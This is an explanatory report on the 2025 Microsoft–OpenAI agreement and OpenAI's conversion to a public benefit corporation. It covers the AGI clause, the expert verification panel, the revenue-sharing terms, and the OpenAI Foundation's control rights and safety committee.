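# The October 2025 Microsoft–OpenAI Agreement and OpenAI's Conversion to a Public Benefit Corporation

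## How OpenAI was built before 2025, and why it needed Microsoft's consent to change

OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. From 2019 the nonprofit controlled a for-profit company that employed most of the staff. On 28 October 2025 OpenAI turned that company into a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose charter names a public benefit that its directors must weigh alongside shareholders' interests. The new company is called OpenAI Group PBC, and the nonprofit that controls it, formerly OpenAI, Inc., is now the OpenAI Foundation. On the same day OpenAI and Microsoft, its largest investor, announced a new agreement that left Microsoft with about 27% of the company.

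Much of the argument over the deal is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI's Charter, a 2018 statement of principles, defines as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Under the old contracts, Microsoft had no right to technology that reached that level. The rest of the argument is about whether the nonprofit still controls the company and what it received for the profits it gave up. Both disputes go back to arrangements that OpenAI made in 2019.

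### The nonprofit and the capped-profit company

OpenAI's founders, among them Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Elon Musk, did not want Google or any other commercial company to be the first to build AGI. They set OpenAI up as a charity so that investors' returns would not steer the research. In a later history of its structure, OpenAI (2024) says it raised $137 million in cash donations, less than a third of it from Musk, along with computing credits and discounts. This was far too little, because OpenAI had come to believe that progress depended on ever more computing power, and in 2019 it estimated that building AGI would take about $10 billion.

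In March 2019 the nonprofit created OpenAI LP, a partnership that could take investors' money, which OpenAI (2019) described as a "capped-profit" company. The nonprofit's board controlled the partnership, and every investor and employee signed an agreement that the Charter came first, even at the cost of their own stake. Only a minority of the board could hold a financial interest in the partnership, and those directors could not vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission, such as payouts.

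The profit cap limited what each investor could earn, and everything above the limit belonged to the nonprofit. OpenAI set the cap for the first round at 100 times the investment. In an example TechCrunch gave at the time, an investor who put in $10 million could receive at most $1 billion. If that stake would otherwise have earned $1.5 billion, the remaining $500 million would have gone to the nonprofit. OpenAI negotiated lower caps with later investors, and in 2021 Altman said the multiple was in "single digits now", according to *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, a post on an internet forum.

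In a July 2019 email that later came out in court, and that GeekWire reported, Microsoft's chief financial officer, Amy Hood, noted that the cap was larger than 90% of public companies and doubted that it was "terribly constraining". Hood was right about a company of ordinary success. But OpenAI expected that, if it succeeded, it would create orders of magnitude more value than it would owe its investors and employees, and it had designed the cap for that case. The nonprofit's claim would then be worth the most, which is why critics later cared so much about the nonprofit losing it.

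### Microsoft's money and the exclusion of AGI

Microsoft invested $1 billion in July 2019, with an option on a second billion, and became OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider. It committed up to $2 billion more in March 2021 and $10 billion in January 2023. The usual total is "more than $13 billion"; Bloomberg's *Microsoft to Get 27% of OpenAI, Access to AI Models Until 2032* puts it at about $13.75 billion. At the 2026 trial of Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, confirmed figures from a January 2023 memo to the company's board, which projected a return of $92 billion on $13 billion. According to GeekWire, a footnote provided for the return to increase by 20% a year from 2025, enough to double it in about four years. Nadella added that the return could just as easily have been zero.

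Microsoft also received a limited licence to use and sell OpenAI's technology. When OpenAI (2019) announced the first investment, it said it would license "some of our pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them. Brockman told Fortune (2019) that OpenAI could choose whether to license any given technology. *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026) reported that the contract, which stayed secret until the trial, defined AGI in almost the same words as the Charter. A 2023 agreement reportedly tied AGI to about $100 billion in profits.

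The nonprofit's board, on which Microsoft had no seat, had the power to decide when OpenAI had attained AGI. OpenAI's old web page on its structure, quoted in CryptoSlate's *AGI is excluded from IP licenses with Microsoft*, said that "the board determines when we've attained AGI".

The exclusion was meant to leave AGI for the nonprofit to govern. Altman said in *Testimony of Sam Altman before the US Senate* (May 2023) that AGI technologies were "explicitly reserved for the Nonprofit". His reason, given three years earlier, was that a successful AGI might capture "all future value in the universe", which no single group of investors should have. The cap limited how much of that value investors could receive. Because the exclusion left AGI itself unlicensed, the nonprofit could have offered everyone cheap access or even handed the technology to a government.

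The arrangement was risky for Microsoft because a board it did not sit on could end its access to new models just when they became most valuable. The board also surprised Microsoft in November 2023 by firing Altman as chief executive. Nadella learned of the decision 10 to 15 minutes before Altman did. Nearly all of OpenAI's employees backed Altman, Microsoft offered to hire the team, and Altman returned within days.

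### The plan of December 2024

By 2024 investors were asking for ordinary shares. On 27 December 2024 OpenAI published a plan to turn the capped-profit company into a PBC that would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business". The nonprofit would no longer control the company. It would exchange its existing interest for valuable shares, hire its own staff and pursue charitable work in fields such as health care, education and science.

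A charity has no owners. Its directors owe their duty to its stated purpose, and the state's attorney general can take them to court if they neglect it. The directors of an ordinary company run it chiefly for its shareholders. A public benefit corporation (PBC) also has shareholders and can pay them without limit, but Delaware law requires its directors to balance the shareholders' interests, the interests of people materially affected by its conduct, and the public benefit in its charter. That duty is weaker than the one in the 2019 agreements, which required putting the mission first.

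Enforcement is also weaker. In April 2025, ten former OpenAI employees joined legal scholars, nonprofit groups and Nobel laureates, including the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton and the economist Joseph Stiglitz, in an open letter, Not for Private Gain (2025). The letter pointed out that the public cannot sue a PBC for neglecting its public benefit. Shareholders can sue, but they have a financial reason to push the balance towards profit.

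The signatories addressed the attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it holds its charitable assets. Both could enforce the nonprofit's purpose, but under the plan they would have lost that power over the people building AGI. The signatories also argued that no price could compensate the nonprofit for losing control. They compared the plan to a charity for the safe development of nuclear technology selling its control of the Manhattan Project in 1943 to fund other charitable work. They also warned that removing the profit cap might move enormous wealth from the public to shareholders.

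Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of AI policy, feared that a well-funded nonprofit on the side would give the PBC too much leeway to become a "normal company", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's pivot to "public benefit" model draws criticism from former executives* (2024). On 9 April 2025, a group of charities led by the San Francisco Foundation petitioned California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, writing that OpenAI had "failed to protect its charitable assets" (Crouse, *How OpenAI's Corporate Structure Works and Why Changing It Matters*, 2025). They wanted those assets independently valued and transferred to charities with no tie to OpenAI.

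### The reversal of May 2025 and OpenAI's case for converting

On 5 May 2025 OpenAI conceded that the nonprofit would keep control of the PBC, in which it would also become a large shareholder. OpenAI (2025) said that its board had decided this after hearing from civic leaders and talking with the offices of both attorneys general. OpenAI still planned to remove the cap on profits. In a letter to employees, Altman wrote that capped profits had made sense when one AGI project looked likely to dominate, but not "in a world of many great AGI companies".

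Ten days later, OpenAI's lawyers answered the charities in a letter to Bonta, *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), which is the fullest statement of the company's case. Their main argument was that OpenAI needed to raise more money. GPT-3, released in 2020, had needed over 17,000 times the computing power of GPT-1, released two years before. Meta planned to spend up to $65 billion on AI in 2025 and Google $75 billion, and neither had a charitable mission. Many potential investors had turned OpenAI down because it could not offer them conventional shares, and those who did invest had made their money conditional on a change of structure. The lack of conventional shares also made it harder to hire. If OpenAI fell behind, the lawyers argued, AGI would end up with a few companies that answered only to private interests. They added that shares in the PBC would give the nonprofit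 money to spend sooner.

The open letter had already answered part of this. It argued that OpenAI's purpose was for AGI to benefit humanity, whoever built it, so a competitive advantage for OpenAI mattered only if humanity was better off with OpenAI in the lead. It also said that OpenAI differed from its rivals because it had a duty to the public, which the plan would have removed. Finally, the letter asked why a simpler share structure required the nonprofit to give up control, since the investor complaints OpenAI cited were about the caps. The reversal supported the letter on that point, because OpenAI went on to offer conventional shares with the nonprofit still in control.

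The lawyers' letter is less convincing about the past. They told Bonta it was "just not true" that OpenAI proposed to eliminate the nonprofit's control over its core work. That was accurate on 15 May, but when the charities filed their petition in April, the published plan still gave the PBC control of the business.

The reversal did not satisfy the consumer group Public Citizen, which in September called the nonprofit "little more than a rubber stamp" for the business and asked the attorneys general to dissolve it. Bonta and Delaware's attorney general, Kathleen Jennings, were still reviewing the plan, and that month they wrote to OpenAI to express "deep concern" about harm to children from chatbots.

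### Microsoft's veto and the year-end deadline

OpenAI needed Microsoft's consent to convert. Court documents show that Microsoft's 2019 investment came with a right to approve "Major Decisions", including changes to the company's structure. Such a decision needed the consent of limited partners (the investors) who had put in a majority of the money, and Microsoft had put in 85%. Michael Wetter, a Microsoft executive, testified that the right covered a conversion into a PBC, but that Microsoft had "zero voting rights" on the board. OpenAI's lawyers had a point when they told Bonta that Microsoft did not control the company, although Microsoft could block a change to its structure.

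Delay favored Microsoft because a financing round led by SoftBank, the Japanese investment group, depended on OpenAI completing the conversion by the end of 2025. The documents that GeekWire examined confirm the condition and the deadline but don't give a sum. TBPN Digest (2025), a secondary summary, gives a figure of $19 billion, which is best treated as a rough indication of what OpenAI stood to lose.

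OpenAI also had leverage. Its board could still declare AGI and cut Microsoft off from later models, and Microsoft needed a new deal to remove both that risk and the cap on its returns. The two sides disagreed widely on OpenAI's value. Morgan Stanley, advising Microsoft, put it at $122 billion to $177 billion, while Goldman Sachs, advising OpenAI, put it at $353 billion. The gap mattered because Microsoft was exchanging a claim with a dollar limit for a percentage of the company, and a lower valuation would give it a larger percentage.

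On 11 September 2025 the companies signed a memorandum of understanding and announced it in a three-sentence statement. The memorandum recorded what each side expected but was not binding, so neither could enforce it in court, and OpenAI still lacked the final consent it needed. Its unpublished terms set Microsoft's stake at 32.5% and allowed 45 days to finish the contract. GeekWire observed that day that the companies had not said what would happen to the AGI clause or to Microsoft's exclusive rights to sell OpenAI's technology on its cloud.

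The same day, OpenAI's chairman announced in *Statement on OpenAI's Nonprofit and PBC* (Taylor, 2025) that the nonprofit would keep control and that its stake "would exceed $100 billion". He used "would" deliberately, because the stake depended on a contract that did not yet exist and on reviews that two attorneys general had not finished.

The deal closed on 28 October, after both attorneys general had set conditions for not opposing it. It valued OpenAI at $500 billion, and new shares issued in the SoftBank round reduced Microsoft's stake from 32.5% to about 27%. Investors and employees now held ordinary stock with no cap on returns. The nonprofit gave up its claim to everything above the old caps and received 26% of the shares, then worth about $130 billion, with a right to more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold.

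## What Microsoft received, and what a finding of AGI would have changed

### The stake

The recapitalization, which exchanged the old capped-profit interests for ordinary shares, left Microsoft with roughly 27% of OpenAI Group PBC, down from 32.5% before recent funding rounds. In the joint announcement of 28 October, OpenAI (2025) valued the stake at about $135 billion, which implies a valuation of about $500 billion for the whole company. The 27% is a share of all equity, including that held by employees and the Foundation, and counts convertible securities as if they had already been converted into shares.

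Nadella told investors the next day that Microsoft had "roughly 10Xed our investment", according to Microsoft's transcript of the call. The stake was already worth more on paper than the $92 billion return in the January 2023 memo to Microsoft's board, which gives some idea of how much Microsoft gained from the removal of the profit cap.

The shares do not let Microsoft appoint directors, a power that belongs to the Foundation. Microsoft's percentage stake has also shrunk as OpenAI's value has risen. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) announced $110 billion of new investment at a valuation of $730 billion before the new money, which made a 27% stake worth about $197 billion. The stake was still about 27% at the end of March, according to om.co's *What Microsoft’s 10-Q Says About OpenAI* (2026), but Microsoft's *Form 10-K* (2026), its annual report for the year to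 30 June, gives about 25%. The same report values OpenAI and the other investments that Microsoft accounts for in the same way at only $12 billion in total, because the accounts follow OpenAI's book value and not the price that investors pay.

### The terms

What Microsoft can do with OpenAI's technology depends more on its contract with OpenAI than on its shares in the company. The companies published summaries of the October agreement and the amendment that OpenAI (2026) announced on 27 April 2026. The summaries refer to Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, and to the API (application programming interface), through which other companies' software uses OpenAI's models.

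| Term | Before October 2025 | October agreement | April amendment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rights to models and products | Licence to pre-AGI technology only | Licence through 2032, including post-AGI models "with appropriate safety guardrails"; excludes OpenAI's consumer hardware | Licence still runs through 2032 |
| Research IP (confidential development methods) | No separate public term | Until the panel verifies AGI or through 2030, whichever comes first | Not in the announcement |
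| Exclusivity | Exclusive licence, and API only on Azure, until AGI | Same, but OpenAI may offer non-API products on any cloud | Licence no longer exclusive; OpenAI may sell everything on any cloud, with Azure normally first |
| Revenue share | OpenAI pays Microsoft a share, reportedly 20% | Continues until the panel verifies AGI, with payments over a longer period | OpenAI pays through 2030 at the same rate, up to a total cap; Microsoft stops paying OpenAI a share |
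| Cloud purchases | Microsoft has a right of first refusal to supply computing power | OpenAI buys a further $250 billion of Azure services; the right of first refusal ends | Azure remains the "primary" cloud; the $250 billion is not in the announcement |
| Who decides that AGI exists | OpenAI's board | OpenAI declares it and an independent expert panel verifies it | Not in the announcement |
| Microsoft's freedom to build AGI | No independent pursuit, as the October wording implies | Free to pursue it alone or with others; compute thresholds apply if it uses OpenAI's IP before AGI is declared | Not in the announcement |

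The October agreement gave OpenAI new rights to develop products with other companies and to sell API access to American national security customers on any cloud. OpenAI could also release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, if they met capability criteria that the announcement did not specify. Microsoft lost its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing power, but OpenAI agreed to buy $250 billion of computing services from it, nearly twice the value of Microsoft's stake. The announcement gave no period for those purchases.

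Microsoft won the freedom to build AGI itself, but any models it develops for that purpose with OpenAI's IP are subject to compute thresholds. The two companies set these well above the size of the systems that trained the leading models of the time and did not publish a figure. The thresholds presumably cap the scale of training, so that Microsoft cannot use OpenAI's own methods to train a far larger model and overtake it. The announcement does not say what happens if a model crosses a threshold.

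### What would have counted as AGI

Under the October agreement, the expert panel had to verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had reached AGI. The announcement expressly ties the end of the revenue share, and the early end of Microsoft's research IP rights, to that verification. It says only that exclusivity lasts "until" AGI, but given the panel's role, this is most naturally read as until verification too. The compute thresholds instead apply until AGI is "declared".

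The test the panel would have applied is less clear. The Charter's definition compares a system's work with people's, but the 2023 agreement reportedly used a profit threshold. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) quotes a December 2024 report by The Information, a technology news outlet. According to that report, OpenAI would reach AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits to which its earliest investors were entitled. Documents that OpenAI gave investors put the total at about $100 billion.

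A system could pass one test and fail the other. It might do most jobs better than people and still earn little, because competitors sold something just as good or OpenAI gave it away. Or a popular assistant might earn $100 billion while replacing few workers. The profit test was less exact than a dollar figure suggests, because it depended on whether the systems could generate the money, which someone would have had to judge in advance. It still protected Microsoft, whose rights could not end until OpenAI had technology that could earn enough to pay the early investors in full.

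The recapitalization made the reported formula hard to apply, because ordinary shares have no maximum return. In their announcements, the companies do not say whether they kept the dollar figure, went back to the Charter's wording or wrote something new.

In the October announcement, the companies also did not name the panel's members or say how many there would be, who would appoint them or what standard of proof they would use. A panel that had to be nearly certain might reject a declaration of AGI that it would accept if it only had to find the claim more likely than not. If OpenAI chose the members, the process might differ little from the old one, in which its board made the decision, while a Microsoft veto over each member could make verification very unlikely. The companies did not provide these details in their statements of February and April 2026.

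### Four cases under the October terms

If OpenAI declared AGI in 2027 and the panel refused to verify it, Microsoft would keep its exclusivity, its research IP and its revenue share, and OpenAI would gain nothing. Before October 2025, the board's decision would have excluded Microsoft from the new technology. A failed declaration might even leave OpenAI worse off than making none, because the public terms, read literally, lift the compute thresholds once OpenAI declares AGI, whatever the panel decides. Microsoft could then train larger models with OpenAI's IP.

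If the panel instead verifies AGI in 2028, Microsoft's exclusivity ends and OpenAI can sell API access through Amazon or Google. OpenAI also stops sharing new revenue, although it might still owe payments on earlier sales, because the October terms spread those payments over a longer period. It can keep its newest methods secret from Microsoft two years or more before the 2030 limit. Microsoft still keeps its shares, its licence covers post-AGI models through 2032, and nothing in the announcement ties the $250 billion of Azure purchases to AGI.

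Microsoft does much better if nobody declares AGI by 2030. Its research IP rights then run their full term, and its licence to models and products still has two years left. VectorShift, in a secondary summary of Microsoft's October 2025 earnings call, says that the revenue share and API exclusivity also lasted only "through AGI or 2030", a limit the joint announcement doesn't mention. If that is right, OpenAI would have regained most of its freedom at the end of 2030 anyway, and would have gained almost nothing from a finding of AGI late that year.

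The public terms contain no procedure for the case where Microsoft builds AGI first. The panel verifies declarations by OpenAI, so an AGI built by Microsoft would not end any of Microsoft's rights. OpenAI would continue sharing its revenue with a competitor that had both its own AGI and a licence to OpenAI's models. The compute thresholds would constrain Microsoft only if it had used OpenAI's IP. In June 2026, *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models* (Sweezy, 2026) reported that Microsoft was developing advanced models of its own.

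OpenAI therefore stood to gain financially from an early finding of AGI, and Microsoft from a late one or none. At the reported rate of 20%, OpenAI owed $20 billion on every $100 billion of sales. Microsoft's 27% stake in OpenAI reduced this conflict but did not remove it. For every dollar of revenue share that OpenAI no longer had to pay, Microsoft would lose a dollar of income and gain about 27 cents, before tax, through its stake.

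### Whether OpenAI could still keep AGI out of commerce

Besides its financial effect, the old exclusion left the nonprofit free not to sell AGI at all. The October agreement removed that choice, at least for Microsoft, by giving the company rights to post-AGI models. The Foundation can still halt a release on safety grounds, but it could no longer withhold a safe AGI system from Microsoft merely because it thought no company should profit from it. The only stated condition on Microsoft's rights is "appropriate safety guardrails", which the announcement does not define.

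One argument for the new arrangement is that a panel of independent experts is a safer judge than a company that stands to save billions by declaring AGI. The panel might have stopped OpenAI from announcing AGI early to escape a contract. This is a good argument for the panel, but it does not justify the wider licence, which covers who may use AGI once it exists. The companies could have created the panel and still left AGI unlicensed. The panel also guards only against a premature declaration, since it has no published power to act if OpenAI builds AGI and does not announce it.

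A stronger argument is that the old option was worth less than it seemed. If the 2023 profit test was in force, the board could not have invoked the exclusion until OpenAI had systems capable of earning about $100 billion, and by then the technology would probably have been in wide commercial use. The board would also have faced enormous pressure. It had failed to make its firing of Altman last, and cutting off the company's largest investor would have been harder. Yet even if the board would have hesitated to act on it, the threat to Microsoft's access was part of OpenAI's bargaining power in 2025. OpenAI lost most of that leverage once Microsoft held a licence to post-AGI models.

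The October terms may have preserved a narrow option for OpenAI to keep an AGI system inside the company. They count models intended only for internal use or research as research IP, and Microsoft's rights to research IP end when the panel verifies AGI. However, the same clause excludes a model's architecture and its weights, the learned numbers that make it work, from research IP, and Microsoft keeps its rights to both. The public wording does not settle which rule covers the weights of an internal model.

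### From the February statement to the April amendment

Amazon, one of Microsoft's main rivals in cloud computing, supplied $50 billion of the investment that OpenAI announced on 27 February 2026. The same day, OpenAI and Microsoft said in a joint statement that the October terms still held. Microsoft kept its exclusive licence, and the revenue share covered OpenAI's sales through other cloud providers. "Stateless" API calls, which keep no memory of earlier requests, would still run only on Azure, even when they came from the Amazon partnership. The companies added that the contract's definition of AGI, and the process for determining whether OpenAI had achieved it, had not changed.

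Exclusivity ended two months later with the April amendment. Microsoft keeps its licence through 2032, but OpenAI can license the same technology to others and sell all its products on any cloud. Microsoft no longer pays OpenAI a share of its revenue from reselling OpenAI's products. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Breaks Free From Exclusive AI Pact With Microsoft* (2026) describes this as Microsoft's compensation for giving up exclusivity. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft continue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", at the same percentage and up to a total cap.

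The announcement gives neither the revenue-sharing rate nor the cap. Ars Technica's *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* (2026) puts the rate at 20%. The Information reported a cap of $38 billion, citing one person with knowledge of the arrangement. Palyekar's *OpenAI, Microsoft agree to cap revenue-sharing at $38 billion, The Information reports* (2026) relayed that figure for Reuters on 11 May and noted that Reuters could not immediately verify it.

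At a 20% revenue share, OpenAI would reach a $38 billion cap after $190 billion of sales. Business Chief's *OpenAI Caps Microsoft Revenue Share at US$38bn* reports an estimate that the cap could save OpenAI $97 billion through 2030. Adding the $38 billion cap to those savings implies that OpenAI would pay about $135 billion without a cap, on sales of about $675 billion. The estimate is a forecast and may prove far off, but it shows how much money could have depended on the panel's decision under the October terms.

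The April announcement does not mention AGI. The conclusion that the AGI clause no longer applies is inferred from the announcement's words about "technology progress". Willison drew that conclusion the same day, qualifying it with "as far as I can tell", and noted that The Verge had done the same. Ars Technica more cautiously called the phrase an "apparent reference" to the clause.

The inference is sound for payments and exclusivity. Whatever OpenAI builds, it must pay Microsoft through 2030 or until it reaches the cap, and Microsoft has already lost the exclusivity that AGI would have ended. Microsoft's licence has covered post-AGI models since October 2025. OpenAI can now license an AGI system to other companies or to a government without waiting for a panel's finding, but under the public terms it cannot refuse one to Microsoft before 2033.

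It is not publicly known whether the expert panel, the research IP term and the compute thresholds survive. The announcement mentions none of them, and the companies published only a short list of terms, not the amended contract. An amendment normally leaves in place whatever it does not change, which is some reason to think all three still stand. Declaring AGI would no longer reduce OpenAI's payments, but if the research IP term stands as written, a declaration verified by the panel before the end of 2030 would end Microsoft's access to OpenAI's confidential methods.

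Microsoft's revenue from OpenAI has kept growing since Microsoft gave up exclusivity. It totaled $24.1 billion in the year to June 2026, including revenue-sharing payments. *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026) reports, based on Microsoft's quarterly filing, that revenue from OpenAI was $10 billion in the following quarter alone, about 11% of Microsoft's total. That was more than Microsoft made from either Xbox or search and advertising.

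## The Foundation's powers and shares on paper

The Foundation owns 26% of OpenAI Group PBC, but its control comes from a special class of shares. It holds all of the Class N common stock, whose owner decides who sits on the PBC's board. Three documents from October 2025 set out this power and the others that the Foundation kept: the PBC's certificate of incorporation, which is its founding document under Delaware law; OpenAI's memorandum of understanding with the California Attorney General (2025); and a statement of no objection from Delaware's attorney general. *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (Delaware Department of Justice, 2025) summarizes Delaware's conditions, which largely match California's.

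### Appointing and removing directors

The Foundation's board has the sole power to appoint the PBC's directors and can also remove them. The Harvard legal scholars Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, trace the appointment power to a clause in the certificate. That clause gives the Foundation a majority of the votes in director elections as long as it owns one Class N share. The Foundation could therefore sell all its ordinary stock and still pick the whole board.

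The Foundation has less power than it did before October 2025, when its board managed the company and could order or forbid anything. It now chooses the people who manage the company, and if it disagrees with them about prices or a partnership, its main remedy is to replace them.

The other shareholders can remove directors too, by a two-thirds vote, but no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. The PBC began with seven directors, so they could remove at most two a year.

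Two published readings of the clause differ on whose shares count in that vote, which affects how much the Foundation's own stake protects a director. Fried and Reiter count only the shares the Foundation does not hold. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), by four critics of the conversion, assumes that the Foundation's 26% also counts.

If every share counts, removing directors takes 66.7% of the total. The Foundation cannot block a removal alone, because it owns 26% and would need more than a third. But the other shareholders own only 74%, so holders of about 90% of their shares would have to support the removal. That figure falls to 83% if new share issues dilute the Foundation to 20%, and to two-thirds if the Foundation sells all its equity. Selling shares to pay for charitable work would therefore gradually make its directors easier to remove.

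On Fried and Reiter's reading, the threshold is always two-thirds of the other shares, so the Foundation's equity gives its directors no protection. Their account of the clause is more specific, so the 90% figure is best treated as the favorable case for the Foundation. On their reading, Microsoft would have the strongest position. At closing it owned 27 of the 74 percentage points of equity held outside the Foundation, or 36%, enough to block a removal by itself. With the 25% stake it reported for June 2026, it would hold close to the one-third of non-Foundation shares needed to do so. All these figures assume one vote per share and treat unconverted securities as shares.

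Under either reading, the Foundation can immediately replace anyone the shareholders remove, so Fried and Reiter think the removal right has "little bite". Not For Private Gain warns, however, that investors could use it against directors they consider too devoted to the mission. Investors cannot use it to appoint their own board, but a director deciding whether to delay a profitable product might still take the threat of removal seriously.

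### Decisions that need the Foundation's approval

While the Foundation holds the Class N shares, the PBC needs its prior written approval to:

- amend the PBC's corporate governance guidelines;
- amend the article of the certificate that states the PBC's public benefit;
- agree to a "deemed liquidation event", which normally means a merger or sale of the company, or sell material assets;
- issue more Class N shares;
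- create or issue other shares that can vote on directors, with an exception for some Class B common stock, such as shares issued in an acquisition;
- change the certificate or bylaws in a way that disproportionately harms the Class N holder.

These rights let the Foundation block a sale of the company and protect its own position. They leave the PBC to run the business, including setting its budget, choosing its chief executive and making contracts with Microsoft. The rights do not explicitly cover a stock market listing, but the PBC would need approval if the new shares could vote on directors and fell outside the exception. Not For Private Gain (2026) has asked OpenAI to confirm that the Foundation's powers would survive a listing, which OpenAI reportedly plans for 2027 or sooner.

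The Foundation's board may also give up the Class N shares, a decision that the California memorandum leaves to the board alone. The Foundation would then lose its approval rights as well as its power over appointments, and the PBC could rewrite its public benefit without the Foundation's approval. The Foundation's directors would have to defend giving up the shares as consistent with their duty to the mission. They would probably have to notify California first, since it would amount to a change of control, but they would not need anyone's permission.

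### Safety and security

OpenAI's certificate makes an exception to the usual balancing duty of a PBC's directors. On "safety and security issues", they "must solely consider the Mission", not shareholders' financial interests or any other interest. Directors who follow this rule have satisfied their legal duty, so investors cannot recover lost profits from them.

On everything else, Delaware law gives directors very little guidance. Fried and Reiter note that directors could give profit a third of the weight, or a fifth. A decision stands if the directors were informed, had no personal stake in it, and chose something that a person of sound judgment could approve. Fried and Reiter conclude that investors have little protection from directors who put the mission first. Goldblatt, in *The Inverted Benefit Corporation*, warns that the same lenient test protects directors who move a mission-driven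 company towards profit. Because the test protects directors in both cases, the choice of directors matters more than the wording of their duty.

The mission-only rule limits the reasons directors may act on but does not dictate their decisions. They may not release a model early to enrich shareholders, but they could release one early if they believed that humanity would be safer with OpenAI ahead of less careful rivals and that OpenAI needed the revenue to stay ahead. OpenAI's lawyers made much the same argument in May 2025 to defend the conversion itself.

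The Foundation has a more direct power through its board's Safety and Security Committee (SSC). The memorandum requires a contract that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the PBC's actions on safety and security. The committee can require safety measures, up to halting a model's release, even where "the applicable risk thresholds would otherwise permit release". Those thresholds are part of OpenAI's own policy for deciding when a model is safe to release.

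The committee's chair cannot sit on the PBC's board but can attend all its meetings and receives the information its directors get. The first chair is Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University.

OpenAI has published neither the September 2024 resolution that set out the committee's authority nor the contract with the PBC. The published passages cover "model development and deployment", which suggests that the committee's oversight extends to training and to models used only inside the company. But they expressly mention halting only a release, not a training run. The Foundation's board can change the committee's authority if it gives California advance notice of any material change.

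The PBC must also provide the Foundation, free of charge, with the staff, research, models and other resources it reasonably needs for its mission. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. The PBC cannot end the arrangement without the Foundation's written consent. On paper, this would let the committee use OpenAI's engineers and computing power to check a model. The main restriction is that the terms of access to research and intellectual property must preserve the property's value, so the Foundation could study a confidential training method but probably not publish it.

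### What counts as a safety issue

The documents do not define "safety and security issues", except to include everything the SSC's members do in that role. Tyler Whitmer, a lawyer who co-wrote the November 2025 statement, argued in an interview for 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI: The nonprofit refuses to die* that the committee may therefore be able to decide its own scope. Fried and Reiter also expect its veto to apply widely, because so many AI projects involve safety questions. If the committee does not act, however, the PBC's directors decide for themselves whether they face a safety issue. As of September 2026, OpenAI had not publicly described how it interprets "safety and security issues".

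The release of a new model is the clearest case. The memorandum mentions it explicitly, the committee can stop it, and the PBC's directors may consider only the mission when deciding on it.

It is much less clear whether the mission-only rule covers lobbying against a safety law. Suppose a state bill would require outside testing of new models, and OpenAI wants to spend money to defeat it. The law would affect how OpenAI tests its systems, so the campaign arguably concerns safety issues "related to the OpenAI enterprise", in the certificate's words. But the committee's known authority is over the company's own safety processes, and a campaign against a bill changes none of them. Not For Private Gain calls it regrettable that the rule does not explicitly cover lobbying. Unless the committee claimed authority over the issue, the PBC's directors could treat it as ordinary business and give weight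 to the cost of compliance.

The timing of a share sale almost certainly falls outside the rule, so OpenAI can weigh its investors' interests as usual when deciding whether to sell stock. If it wanted to rush out a model to raise the share price before a sale, the rule would apply to the model's release but not to the sale that created the pressure. Goldblatt sees this kind of gap as a general weakness of the structure, which does not cover "sustained commercial pressure that never triggers a formal checkpoint". For example, a series of budgets that each moved a few more researchers from safety work to products might never come before the committee.

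### What the attorneys general can do

California's attorney general gets at least 21 days' written notice before the Foundation consents to a change of control of the PBC, a change to its mission or a material reduction in the Class N rights. The same applies before either organization moves its headquarters out of California. The 21 days start only once the notice contains all the material facts. The attorney general can hire experts to review the change, and the Foundation, not the PBC, must pay their reasonable costs.

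Members of a Foundation board committee must be available to meet the attorney general's office twice a year, and senior PBC staff four times a year. Whitmer regards these numbers as a minimum, since OpenAI would find it hard to refuse a request for more meetings. The PBC must also publish a report on its progress towards the mission at least once a year.

None of this gives the attorney general a veto. If the Foundation gives notice that it will approve a merger and California objects, the state has to persuade a court to stop it, and three weeks is a short time to do that. Disputes over the memorandum go to the Superior Court in San Francisco. Delaware's attorney general can sue the Foundation's directors for neglecting their duty to the mission, for example by keeping PBC directors who undermine it. Whitmer thinks the written conditions make it easier for both states to bring a case, because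 the states could point to a specific broken promise as well as a general breach of duty.

Shareholders could also sue to enforce the directors' duty to balance interests, but until the PBC lists its stock, they need to hold at least 2% of the shares, a stake worth about $10 billion at closing. Whitmer knew of no reported case in which shareholders had sued to enforce a PBC's mission, but thought the mission-only rule would improve their chances.

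### The Foundation's equity and the warrant

The Foundation received a 26% stake worth about $130 billion at closing, while press reports in January 2025 had suggested roughly $30 billion for the nonprofit under the original plan. In exchange, the nonprofit gave up an equity stake that Reuters had put at about 2% in 2023, and its claim to profits above the caps.

The Foundation's 26% stake is worth more than its old right to profits above the caps if OpenAI does moderately well, but less in the extreme case for which OpenAI had designed the cap. Suppose, for illustration, that the old caps would have let investors and employees take $1 trillion in total. If OpenAI eventually paid out $800 billion, the old right would have brought the nonprofit nothing, while the 26% stake would bring it $208 billion. If OpenAI paid out $5 trillion, the old right would have brought in $4 trillion and the stake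 would bring in $1.3 trillion. The two are equal at a payout of about $1.35 trillion. This comparison leaves out dilution and the nonprofit's old 2% stake.

The Foundation's warrant, a right to receive further shares, returns some of what the Foundation lost in that extreme case. OpenAI's *Our structure* describes the trigger as a share price that "increases greater than tenfold after 15 years". Not For Private Gain describes a tenfold rise over, or within, 15 years. OpenAI's wording could mean that only the price at the end of the period counts, while the critics' wording suggests that the Foundation could qualify earlier. A tenfold rise from the share price at the deal's closing implies a company worth roughly $5 trillion, or more if OpenAI issues new shares. Over 15 years, the share price would have to grow about 17% a year.

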